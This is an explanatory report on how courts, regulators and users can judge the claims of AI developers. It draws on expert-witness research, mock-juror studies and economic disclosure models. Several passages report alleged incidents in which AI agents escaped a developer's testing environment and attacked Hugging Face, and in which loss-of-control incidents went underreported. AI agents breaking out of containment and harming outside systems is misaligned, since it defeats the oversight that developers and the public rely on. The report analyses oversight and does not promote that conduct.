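# How courts, regulators and users can oversee AI developers who understand the system far better than they do

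## What does the overseer lack, and what would count as help?

The people who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) usually did not build the systems they judge. Courts decide whether a developer must pay when a chatbot does harm. Regulators decide whether a developer has kept its safety promises, and users decide, often within seconds, whether to believe an answer. Each is an overseer, someone who must accept or reject a claim about a system. The overseen party is the developer or AI system whose claims or conduct are in question, and it usually supplies most of the evidence. Law, economics, psychology and AI research have produced mechanisms for helping the less informed side decide well, including competing expert witnesses, compulsory disclosure, inspections and staged debates between AI systems. Whether any of them works depends on what the overseer lacks.

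*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a product-liability suit in a San Francisco court against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. People who have never trained a language model will have to decide whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm.

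A regulator's dispute with a developer may start with a document. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control over the AI. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did publish evaluations under a different internal framework. Anyone reading the cards can see that the tiers are missing, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the models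 are dangerous.

Users face the most ordinary version of the problem when they decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he put off care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. He had to decide whether to believe the advice long before any court saw the matter.

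### Three gaps

An information gap exists when the overseen party has facts that the overseer has not seen. Developers know which data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this stays undisclosed, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or intellectual property. An expertise gap exists when the overseer has the facts but cannot interpret them. An access gap exists when the overseer could in principle test a developer's claim but lacks the system, money, time or legal power to do it.

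Closing one of these gaps can leave the others unchanged. Suppose a judge in a chatbot case orders the developer to hand over a million log files, the stored records of conversations. The court can now see what the chatbot wrote, which closes much of the information gap but does nothing about the expertise gap. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in his son's exchanges with ChatGPT over three sessions. Anyone with the logs can make that count, but interpreting it is harder. The court would need to know whether the boy or the chatbot introduced the words, whether the chatbot returns to a user's favourite words just as often in harmless conversations, and whether a different version would have changed the subject.

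Suppose the judge now has an expert, who reads the logs and suspects that a change in training made the model too ready to agree with people in distress. To test this, she has to run the version in use at the time and the version before it on the same messages. The developer controls both versions and may have retired one of them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists retired models among the obstacles to AI litigation. She also needs computing power and weeks of work. This is the access gap, and paying for an expert does not close it. Even if the court obtained all of that for her, her tests would show how the model behaves, but not what the company's managers knew when they released it. That evidence is in memos that nobody has yet requested, so the information gap remains open too.

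Cen and colleagues studied disputes over AI and older automated systems and found seven things that one side typically has and the other lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Data, documentation and logs belong mostly to the information gap. Computing power and infrastructure belong to the access gap. The model belongs to both, because overseers lack information about it and need access to test it. Cen and colleagues add that one form of access can often substitute for another. An outsider with little access to the model may still learn much of what they need from good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests. An overseer therefore does not always have to close each gap completely.

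Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrections. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On paper, these powers address the lack of both information and access. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office still depends on the developers' own views of what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Even a regulator who received every test result would still lack expertise if it had no independent view of what a good test looks like.

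Two further problems remain even when an overseer can compel disclosure. First, the overseer may not know that there is anything to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company uses only internally, and that they may need this information to establish that they have jurisdiction. Second, the developer does not have some of the relevant facts. If anyone knows what happens when people use a tool at work or in a clinic, it is the organisations that deploy it, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that often no one collects this information, which leaves no record to disclose.

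### Why motives matter as well as knowledge

Unequal knowledge becomes a serious problem when the better-informed party also has a stake in the decision. If that party wanted only what the overseer wants, the overseer could ask and believe the answer.

All the studies supporting a system can involve someone with a stake in it, as happened with TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant access to the program's source code, partly because peer-reviewed validation studies already existed. A New Jersey appeals court later noted that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, was an author of six of the seven studies, and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement. Cen and colleagues point out that the California court had used evidence from an interested party as the reason to deny the independent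 test that might have rebutted it. The studies may still be right, but they are much weaker evidence than seven independent studies would be.

An interested party can mislead in different ways, which need different remedies. Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. Selective disclosure is showing true evidence that favours oneself and withholding the rest. Honest overconfidence is believing a claim that the evidence does not support.

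California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, raises all three possibilities. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests while failing to follow its own policies. If company officials knew the assurances were false when they gave them, they were lying. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly, figures that Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) contrasts. Even if all 27 public reports were accurate,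 such selective disclosure could leave the public with a badly wrong picture. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. If it had trusted its own monitoring to catch such an attack, it looks overconfident, at least on that point.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

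Penalties for false statements deter liars but do little against selective disclosure, where every statement is true. There, the overseer needs the power to demand what was left out, or an opponent of the developer who has a reason to look for it. Neither penalties nor document requests are enough against honest overconfidence, because the developer's files contain the same mistake as its statements, and only a test by someone else will expose it.

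### Why a weaker judge can succeed at all

Overseers can judge developers who know more than they do because checking a claim often takes far less knowledge than making it. Most people cannot solve a cubic equation such as x³ − 4x² − 31x + 70 = 0, but anyone told that x = 7 is a solution can substitute it: 343 − 196 − 217 + 70 = 0. The values 2 and −5 pass the same check, and since a cubic has at most three solutions, the list is complete. The check does not rely on trust, so it works even if the solver is a liar or a machine with an interest in the answer.

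The claim that a model will behave safely in new situations cannot be checked this way. It covers an unlimited range of cases, most of which nobody has written down, and there is no value to substitute. The obvious check is to test the model many times. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in a thousand. A service with ten million conversations a day could still produce close to 10,000 failures daily. Even this guarantee holds only if the tests resemble actual use, and in new situations they may not.

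*Position* (2026) examines whether tests of behaviour can support the safety claims that laws now demand. For each of 21 requirements, it compares the level of access implicitly needed to produce the required evidence with the highest level that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. It calls the shortfall an audit gap. Some of these gaps would close if developers granted more access under controlled conditions. Others would remain with the tools that evaluators now use at scale, because closing them requires scientific progress as well as permission.

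A developer's claim that its system is safe is very hard to prove, but a single reproducible failure refutes it, and a lay judge can often recognise a failure that someone else has found. This is much of the case for giving knowledgeable critics a reason to search for failures.

### What would count as evidence that a mechanism helps

The most direct evidence that a mechanism helps is how often overseers using it reach a conclusion that matches a truth established some other way. Experimenters can set up cases where the truth is known. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants read a chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine and rated the chatbot, then rated it again after learning whether its answer was correct. Because the researchers chose whether each answer was correct, they could separate its actual accuracy from how accurate it seemed to participants.

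When a court or regulator reaches a verdict, there is usually no better answer to check it against. Events sometimes reveal the right answer, as when the agents got out of OpenAI's testing environment, but they do so unevenly. A safeguard's failure may be obvious, while a safeguard that has held only by luck looks the same as one that works. Most accuracy figures therefore come from laboratory experiments, which need questions with known answers. The claims overseers most need help with, such as those about safety in new situations, have no known answers to test against.

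In real cases, the evidence is more often that hidden facts came out. In 2016 a federal court in New York ordered disclosure of the source code of FST, a DNA program built on the same general method as TrueAllele. An audit found that FST left out certain weakly informative stretches of DNA. Its documentation did not reveal this, and later work showed that the omission overstated the likelihood of guilt. Finding this out was plainly a gain, but it does not show how often courts with such audits reach the right verdict, or how many other facts stayed hidden. Disclosure may even end the inquiry, since Cen and colleagues found that the parties often settled when courts forced flaws into the open.

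Participants' satisfaction is the easiest evidence to collect but the least informative about correctness, because a smooth procedure can leave everyone content with the wrong answer. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of medical studies, found that people often judged AI answers more complete or more helpful than physicians' answers. In one of the studies it covers, physicians rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. Satisfaction still carries some information about correctness. *But it sounded confident*, a study of AI medical advice, found that inaccuracy lowered participants' trust more than any other factor tested, though some participants missed the errors and disclaimers did not reliably protect them. Satisfaction also matters because people are more likely to accept a decision they regard as fair.

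To count as help, a mechanism must make the judge more accurate than in two baseline cases. In the first, the judge works alone from the question and public information. In the second, the judge also hears from one expert who has a stake in the answer, which is roughly a regulator's position when it reads a developer's safety report. AI researchers call the laboratory version of this second case consultancy.

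The second baseline can be worse than the first. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the expert argues for the right one half the time. Let r be the share of cases in which the judge follows the expert when the expert is right, and w the share when the expert is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then ½ + (r − w)/2, so it depends only on how much more persuasive the expert is when right than when wrong. A judge who follows the expert 90% of the time either way scores 50%, the same as guessing. If r is 80% and w is 60%, accuracy is 60%, so a judge who would have scored 65% alone does worse with the expert's advice.

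People can tell reliable AI advisers from unreliable ones to some extent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with scientific reasoning questions and an AI adviser that sometimes argued for false answers. Participants who learned the correct answers as they went along relied more on an adviser with a good record than on one with a bad record. Yet after four errors in a row, the bad adviser still persuaded them 61% of the time, even though they judged the advisers' accuracy fairly well. Outside the laboratory, overseers rarely learn the correct answers.

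An average can also hide the cases that matter. If 95% of a developer's claims are true, an overseer who believes all of them scores 95% but catches none of the false ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) shows why right and wrong answers need separate figures. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

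## Can a lay judge tell which of two experts is right?

When one side's expert has a stake in the case, the usual courtroom remedy is for the other side to hire its own. If the developer's witness overstates the evidence, the plaintiff's witness has a reason to point it out. But the judge or jury must then choose between the two on a subject they needed an expert to explain. Learned Hand, who later became a federal judge, raised this objection in 1901. He wrote that jurors have to weigh two statements based on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own", although courts call experts because jurors are not competent to do that. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes this passage alongside a federal appeals court's admission in 1995 that its judges were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

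In 1998 the legal philosopher Scott Brewer turned Hand's complaint into a full argument, which Dillon (2018) sets out in *Expertise on Trial*. Non-experts cannot follow the substance of an expert dispute, so they have to rely on indirect signs. They can look for plain lapses of logic, such as self-contradiction, but few errors in technical work are that visible. They can judge by demeanour, which has no particular connection with being right. Or they can judge by credentials, which don't help when both sides have similarly qualified experts. Brewer concluded that a non-expert choosing between two sincere and similarly qualified scientists will on average do no better than chance.

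Brewer was mainly concerned with how courts reason. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept even its correct verdicts. He proposed giving cases with competing scientific experts to people who have both legal authority and a grounding in scientific method.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

The coin toss applies only when the indirect signs are missing or conflict. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how much such signs can help a novice. He defines a novice as someone who has no opinions in a field, or too little confidence in them to rely on them, and calls the novice's choice between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. Jurors face a similar problem with eyewitnesses. They did not see the crime, but they can learn whether each witness was at the scene and how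 good each one's eyesight is. Goldman lists five comparable checks on experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Suppose a plaintiff claims that an update made a chatbot too ready to agree with people in distress. The plaintiff's expert says the update caused the harm, and the developer's expert says the update's effect was too small to matter.

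The experts' arguments help the judge only as far as she can assess them. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can check whether it is true, and esoteric if she can't. The judge can confirm that the developer's test set contained no long conversations, but she cannot tell whether including some would have changed the result. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, Goldman thinks the judge may treat this as an inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. Speed and fluency are much weaker signs, because coaching produces them too. In AI cases, even the better sign can mislead. The developer's expert may have an answer to everything because he has spent months with the model, while the opposing expert has to concede that she could not run the old version. She then loses the exchange because she had less access, even if she is right about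 the update.

Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X and Y stand for two experts each endorsing a claim H. A novice who hears both should multiply the odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

If each expert is right 80% of the time and the novice starts at even odds, one endorsement raises the probability of H to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second fraction equals 1 and the probability stays at 80%, however many such followers X has. The same is true if Y sometimes disagrees with X but is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

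In the chatbot suit, ten specialists who were convinced by reading the developer's evaluation may therefore provide little more evidence than one, whereas a specialist who ran separate tests provides independent evidence. TrueAllele had the same weakness, because its developer took part in all seven validation studies. A whole field can also share an error. A 2015 investigation found that the FBI's hair analysts had systematically overstated the value of their evidence (Martire, 2023, *In What Way Are You Qualified?*). Anyone who had polled those analysts earlier would have heard the same overstatement many times.

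In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not always true and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if followers chose their leader carefully, because their choice would then be some evidence that the leader is reliable. A court would still need to know how they chose, and it can rarely find that out.

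Third-party appraisals include degrees, professional posts and ratings by other specialists. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. They therefore share the problem of independence. Brewer adds that someone must also vouch for the people who vouch, which creates a regress. In AI, a person who has trained large models at a leading developer is probably better placed than most academics to explain what an update does, but the job that gives her this knowledge may also give her an interest in the answer.

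Novices can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference does not show which reports were wrong, because companies may have sponsored the more promising drugs. But a reader who knew no oncology could reasonably give a favourable report less weight after learning that the drug's manufacturer had paid for it.

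Checking the experts' interests works best when only one of them has something to gain. Many AI specialists have worked for developers or accepted their funding, and the plaintiff's expert earns fees too. The US Supreme Court was already complaining in 1858 that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount", a remark that *Trials & tribulations* quotes. If both experts have an interest, the judge has to compare how much each has at stake. A witness who owns shares in the developer has more to gain than one who accepted a small research grant from it years ago.

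Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may become ones that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether the astronomers were right. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. Once the agents had escaped from OpenAI's testing environment in July, anyone could see that a prediction of secure containment had failed. But nobody will ever observe whether a different version of a chatbot would have spared a particular user from harm.

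Even when predictions can be checked, a short record is weak evidence. Suppose one expert answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another 60%. If each answers only five, the weaker expert will tie or beat the stronger one 36% of the time. AI models change so quickly that an expert may have few earlier predictions about comparable systems. A court could at least ask both experts for predictions they put on record before the dispute began.

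An expert's self-reported record is even weaker evidence. LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023), in *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*, describe the case of Ledura Watkins, whom a jury convicted of murder in 1976. The only physical evidence against him was a single hair. The prosecution's expert testified that he had done thousands of hair analyses and had never been wrong, a claim that is informative only if someone has compared the analyses with the truth. LaBat and colleagues call the testimony misleading and the verdict a mistake.

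Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes have good grounds for preferring one expert, but he admits that jurors cannot leave the courtroom to research the experts' track records. A later objection is that applying his criteria in hard cases itself takes some expertise. In the chatbot suit, for example, the judge has to know which data, tools and assumptions two evaluations share to decide whether they are independent.

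### How much science do judges know?

American judges face this problem before jurors do, because they decide which experts the jury may hear. For much of the twentieth century, most courts asked only whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability themselves. General acceptance and peer review still count, but judges should also consider whether the theory is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be wrong, and how often the method gives a wrong answer. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this approach would turn judges into amateur scientists. Most states have adopted at least part of it.

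Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges to find out whether they could assess scientific evidence. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and 4% of error rate. One judge explained falsifiability by saying, "I would want to know if the evidence was falsified." The interviewers offered definitions on request, but only one judge asked what an error rate was. According to Dillon, 88% of the judges still called falsifiability useful, and 91% said the same of error rate.

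About 35% of judges clearly misunderstood falsifiability and 10% clearly misunderstood error rate, so these figures do not mean that 95% had the ideas wrong. The rest gave answers too vague to classify. Vagueness would still be a serious handicap in an AI case, because someone who cannot explain an error rate will struggle to see why a chatbot that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail thousands of times a day.

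A newer survey suggests that judges still have little training. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, questioned 164 judges from 39 states who had all taken part in programmes of the National Judicial College, which trains judges. Only 29.6% reported more than a week of training in forensic science. Because these judges had sought out some further education, the figure for all judges may be lower. They tended to underestimate the error rates of forensic methods, though by much less than lay people and lawyers do. Judges with more training reported excluding a larger share of the evidence. They may have learned to spot bad science, or they may have become stricter with all forensic evidence.

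Experiments on judges test this more directly, because the researchers decide which evidence is bad. In one, Florida judges read about a psychologist's research for a workplace harassment case. Some read about a valid study, and others read about one that lacked a control group, had a confound (a second factor that could explain the result) or had an experimenter who might have biased it. The judges admitted the evidence at the same rate whichever version they read. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes this experiment and a later one, in which Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Margaret Bull Kovera gave 111 judges and 95 attorneys a summary of a case where a psychologist had tested a litigant's intelligence. The test was either reliable and blind (the psychologist had no expectation about the score), reliable but not blind, or blind but unreliable.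 These differences didn't change the judges' rulings or their ratings of the science.

Attorneys gave the judges little help. They rated the unreliable test lower but were no more likely to ask the court to exclude it. In an earlier study, 95% of attorneys said they would try to exclude the opposing expert whatever the quality of the research, so such a request would hardly help a judge spot weak research.

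Replacing juries with judges might not solve the problem either. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) calls judges' supposed cognitive superiority exaggerated at best, and Dillon reports that judges and jurors make many of the same reasoning errors.

### Scepticism and sensitivity

The *Daubert* court expected opposing experts and cross-examination to expose any bad science that judges let through. An opposing expert can make jurors more sceptical, meaning that they believe all experts less, or more sensitive, meaning that they better distinguish sound testimony from flawed testimony. The invented figures below illustrate why the difference matters. They show the share of jurors who side with the first expert, and the resulting accuracy if half of all such testimony is flawed.

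| | Sound testimony | Flawed testimony | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Opposing expert produces scepticism | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposing expert produces sensitivity | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Scepticism can still improve verdicts where most testimony is flawed. The general drop in belief from 70% to 50% raises accuracy from 38% to 50% if 80% of testimony is flawed, but lowers it from 62% to 50% if only 20% is.

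In 2008 Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested which of the two effects occurs. Community members read the transcript of a fictional criminal trial in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some read no opposing expert, some read a standard prosecution expert, and some read a prosecution expert who addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read any opposing testimony returned more guilty verdicts. It made no difference whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the opponent addressed its methods, so the effect was scepticism, as the table defines it.

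When the opposing expert discussed methods, jurors' ratings of the research were slightly more sensitive to its quality, but the difference was only marginally significant and did not appear in their verdicts. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005), a traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical, though some changes to the format seemed worth testing further. In her review, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera suggests that jurors became sceptical because, on hearing two experts disagree, they concluded that the field had not accepted the research and then doubted both experts.

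The extra guilty verdicts arose because the expert under attack was helping the defence. Jurors who stop listening to experts have to decide the case on the remaining evidence, which hurts whichever side needed its expert more. In a chatbot suit, that side is often the plaintiff, who has to prove that the product caused the harm. A developer could therefore benefit from a confusing dispute between experts even if its own expert convinced nobody.

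*Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) reports a more encouraging result. In the experiment, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault trial in which a forensic expert overstated what a hair comparison could show. Some then received testimony from a defence expert, and others received instructions from the judge. The defence expert made jurors more aware of the limits of the evidence and led to more not-guilty verdicts, while the judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts.

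This shows that an opposing expert can undo the damage from bad testimony. But the hair testimony was invalid in every version of the trial, so the experiment did not test how jurors would have treated valid testimony after hearing the same defence expert. Jurors would have acquitted more often whether that expert had made them sceptical of all expert testimony or sensitive to its quality. The better understanding that Eastwood and Caldwell found suggests sensitivity, and an exaggerated claim about a hair may be easier to explain than a confounded experiment. Levett and Kovera's experiment is the better test of whether jurors can tell good testimony from bad, because it varied the quality of the first expert's research.

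### Cross-examination, credentials and deliberation

Cross-examination has helped jurors notice simple flaws in expert evidence but not subtler ones. In the experiments that Kovera's review covers, well-informed questioning helped them notice that a study lacked a control group. It did not help when a measure failed to capture what it was supposed to measure, or when a psychological test was unreliable. In some versions of Chorn and Kovera's second experiment, with 192 mock jurors, the expert even admitted under cross-examination that her own expectations could have made her intelligence test invalid, but this did not help jurors evaluate the test any better.

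Evidence about AI can have either kind of flaw. A developer's study that never ran the previous version of the chatbot has no comparison group, and a good cross-examiner might get a jury to understand this flaw. If a study does compare versions but the people scoring the conversations knew which version produced each one, it has the subtler flaw that mock jurors have tended to miss.

Jurors may also rely too much on judges to screen evidence. They are less critical of scientific evidence when it is presented at trial than when they read it elsewhere, apparently because they assume that courts admit only valid evidence. If judges admit weak evidence because they expect jurors to notice its flaws, and jurors trust it because a judge admitted it, neither examines it properly.

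People rely more on an expert's credentials when the testimony is hard to follow. Dillon describes an experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues in which mock jurors who heard highly complex testimony based their beliefs on the experts' credentials. Courts encourage this to some extent, since a standard American instruction tells jurors to consider a witness's qualifications along with the reasoning. Martire doubts that lay people can reliably judge an expert's quality from the signs available to them.

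She uses the 1992 film *My Cousin Vinny* to show how persuasive a display of knowledge can be. A prosecutor tests the expertise of an out-of-work hairdresser, who once worked in her father's garage, by asking about the ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a 327-cubic-inch engine. The hairdresser replies that Chevrolet did not make that engine until 1962. The prosecutor accepts her as an expert, and so does the audience. Yet hardly anyone in a cinema can check the date, and a wrong one would have been just as convincing.

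Dillon's review finds that jurors generally engage critically with experts, although courts have long feared that lay people give experts too much weight (Saks, 2023). Levett and Kovera's jurors became, if anything, too dismissive. But jurors often have no way to tell which testimony to doubt.

Deliberation may help jurors judge between experts. In *Mock jurors judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 college students listened to a civil trial with one high-quality and one low-quality expert. After they deliberated in juries, their ratings of the defendant's culpability were more in line with the better expert than before. The shift was larger among students who enjoy effortful thinking less. Visual explanation also looks promising. Kovera's review describes an experiment in which an opposing expert did make jurors more sensitive to reliability, by using a visual demonstration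 to show them the flaws in the first expert's study and the consequences of those flaws.

### What mock trials can show

In a mock trial, unlike in a real one, researchers can randomly assign people to versions that differ in only one respect, so they can tell what caused a difference in verdicts. That difference is more useful than the percentage of mock jurors who convict, which is a poor guide to how often real juries would.

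Written transcripts leave out voices, faces and exhibits, which could bias the results in either direction. Real jurors might learn more from a skilled expert with a good diagram than readers learn from a transcript, but they might also be misled more by a charming expert who is wrong. Readers also spend far less time on a case than jurors in a long trial, and many decide alone.

Student jurors may not represent typical jurors, since they are younger and more used to studying. But students are probably not the only people who have difficulty with flawed science. Levett and Kovera used members of the community, and the 111 real judges in Chorn and Kovera's experiment missed similar flaws. Small samples are a bigger worry when an experiment finds no benefit. If researchers divide 192 jurors among several versions of a trial, the groups are so small that the experiment could miss a modest improvement.

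Goldman's warning about independence also applies to this research. Kovera co-authored most of these studies on opposing experts and cross-examination, including the one with the visual demonstration, so their matching results are weaker evidence than the same results from unconnected teams would be. Dillon points out that several of the more optimistic studies judged whether expert testimony had improved jurors' decisions by how closely those decisions matched a judge's. If judges and jurors overlook the same flaw, they can agree and both be wrong.

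## When does competition between informed parties bring out the truth?

In experiments such as Levett and Kovera's, researchers wrote the experts' testimony and studied how jurors responded to it. Real parties choose what to say and what to leave out, and a judge who understands their motives can learn from both choices. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out conditions under which even a judge with no technical knowledge would reach the truth this way.

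### Silence as bad news

The simplest argument involves only one informed party. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose a developer has run a safety test whose possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely. It can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot forge it. A regulator wants to estimate the score accurately, and the developer wants the estimate to be as high as possible.

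If developers never published, the regulator's best estimate would be the average, 2.5. A developer with a 3 or a 4 would then gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, any silent developer must have a 1 or a 2, so the regulator's estimate for it falls to 1.5. Now a developer with a 2 gains by publishing as well. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, so the regulator can infer that any developer still silent has a 1. Selective disclosure fails because the regulator assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

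For this to work, the regulator has to know that the test exists and that the developer ran it. As Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, point out, unravelling breaks down when a silent party may simply have nothing to show. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. Those with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among them, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is

(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 2) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17.

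A developer with a result of 2 does better by not publishing it, while one with a 3 still publishes. Making the test compulsory would restore the original argument, even if publishing the result remained optional, because silence could no longer mean that there was no test.

### Two parties with the same evidence

Unravelling also needs a suspicious regulator. A naive regulator, who never asks what evidence is missing, will believe a developer that shows its two good results and hides its two bad ones.

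Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competition between the parties to solve this problem. For other judges, competition is enough when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and both hold the evidence, but not in general. If the plaintiff has the same four test results as the developer, she will produce the two bad ones. More generally, any mistake the judge is about to make will hurt one of the parties, and that party can prevent it by showing the evidence. The judge does not have to know what to ask for, or even which side is hiding something.

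The argument fails if a mistake hurts none of the competing parties. Two rival developers appearing before a regulator may disagree about everything except a weakness that both their models share, and neither has a reason to bring it up.

### Statements that nobody can check

Both arguments assume that a party can hide evidence but not fake it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the opposite case, cheap talk, in which speakers face no direct penalty for what they say and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing.

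Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer always wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth. The developer can then credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The regulator estimates 0.35 if she hears "below" and 0.85 if she hears "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose true risk is exactly 0.7 wants an estimate of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. Developers with lower risks prefer to say "below" and those with higher risks prefer "above", so both messages are honest. But if the developer wants an estimate 0.25 or more below the truth, no message is credible and the regulator should ignore them all.

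Much testimony falls between these extremes, because a party can distort the facts but only at a cost. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, model a dispute over an amount, such as damages, in which both parties know the right figure and the cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the exaggeration. A party who testifies alone overstates the figure by one unit. The arbiter expects this, subtracts one and reaches the right answer. If both testify and the arbiter averages their figures, each has half as much influence and exaggerates half as much, so the total cost of exaggeration falls from 0.5 to 0.25 even though both parties now exaggerate.

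In this model, adding a second party saves money but does not improve accuracy, because the arbiter already knows how much to subtract for exaggeration. A court that does not know how much AI developers exaggerate their test results cannot make that correction.

### The case for advocates

In party-led (adversarial) procedure, typical of the United States and Britain, the two sides find and present the evidence. In judge-led (inquisitorial) procedure, more common in continental Europe, the judge takes an active part in the investigation. Shin argues in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) that party-led procedure is better even if the judge is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

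An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a single document would settle whether a chatbot update caused a user's harm, and it is equally likely to favour either side. The developer would find it 90% of the time, the plaintiff 30%, and a judge investigating alone 60%, the average of the two. The judge would be right whenever she found the document and in half of the other cases, or 80% of the time overall.

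Now suppose the judge leaves the search to the parties, and each shows the document only if it helps their case. A document that favours the developer reaches the court 90% of the time, but one that favours the plaintiff only 30% of the time. If neither party produces the document, the chance that it favours the plaintiff is 87.5%, so the judge should rule for the plaintiff. The judge is then right every time the plaintiff deserves to win and 90% of the time when the developer does, or 95% of the time overall. The judge's advantage comes entirely from knowing which side was more likely to have the document.

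Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that advocates are also easier to motivate. A regulator deciding whether to tighten the rules on a model, loosen them or leave them alone could hire one investigator to look for evidence in both directions, and pay a bonus if the findings lead to a change. But an investigator who found a strong case for tightening would have a reason to stop there, because evidence for loosening would cancel it out and cost him the bonus. Two investigators, one paid to argue for tightening and the other for loosening, would both keep looking. Each would hide evidence that hurt their own case, but the other would be searching for that evidence.

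### What advocates do to the evidence

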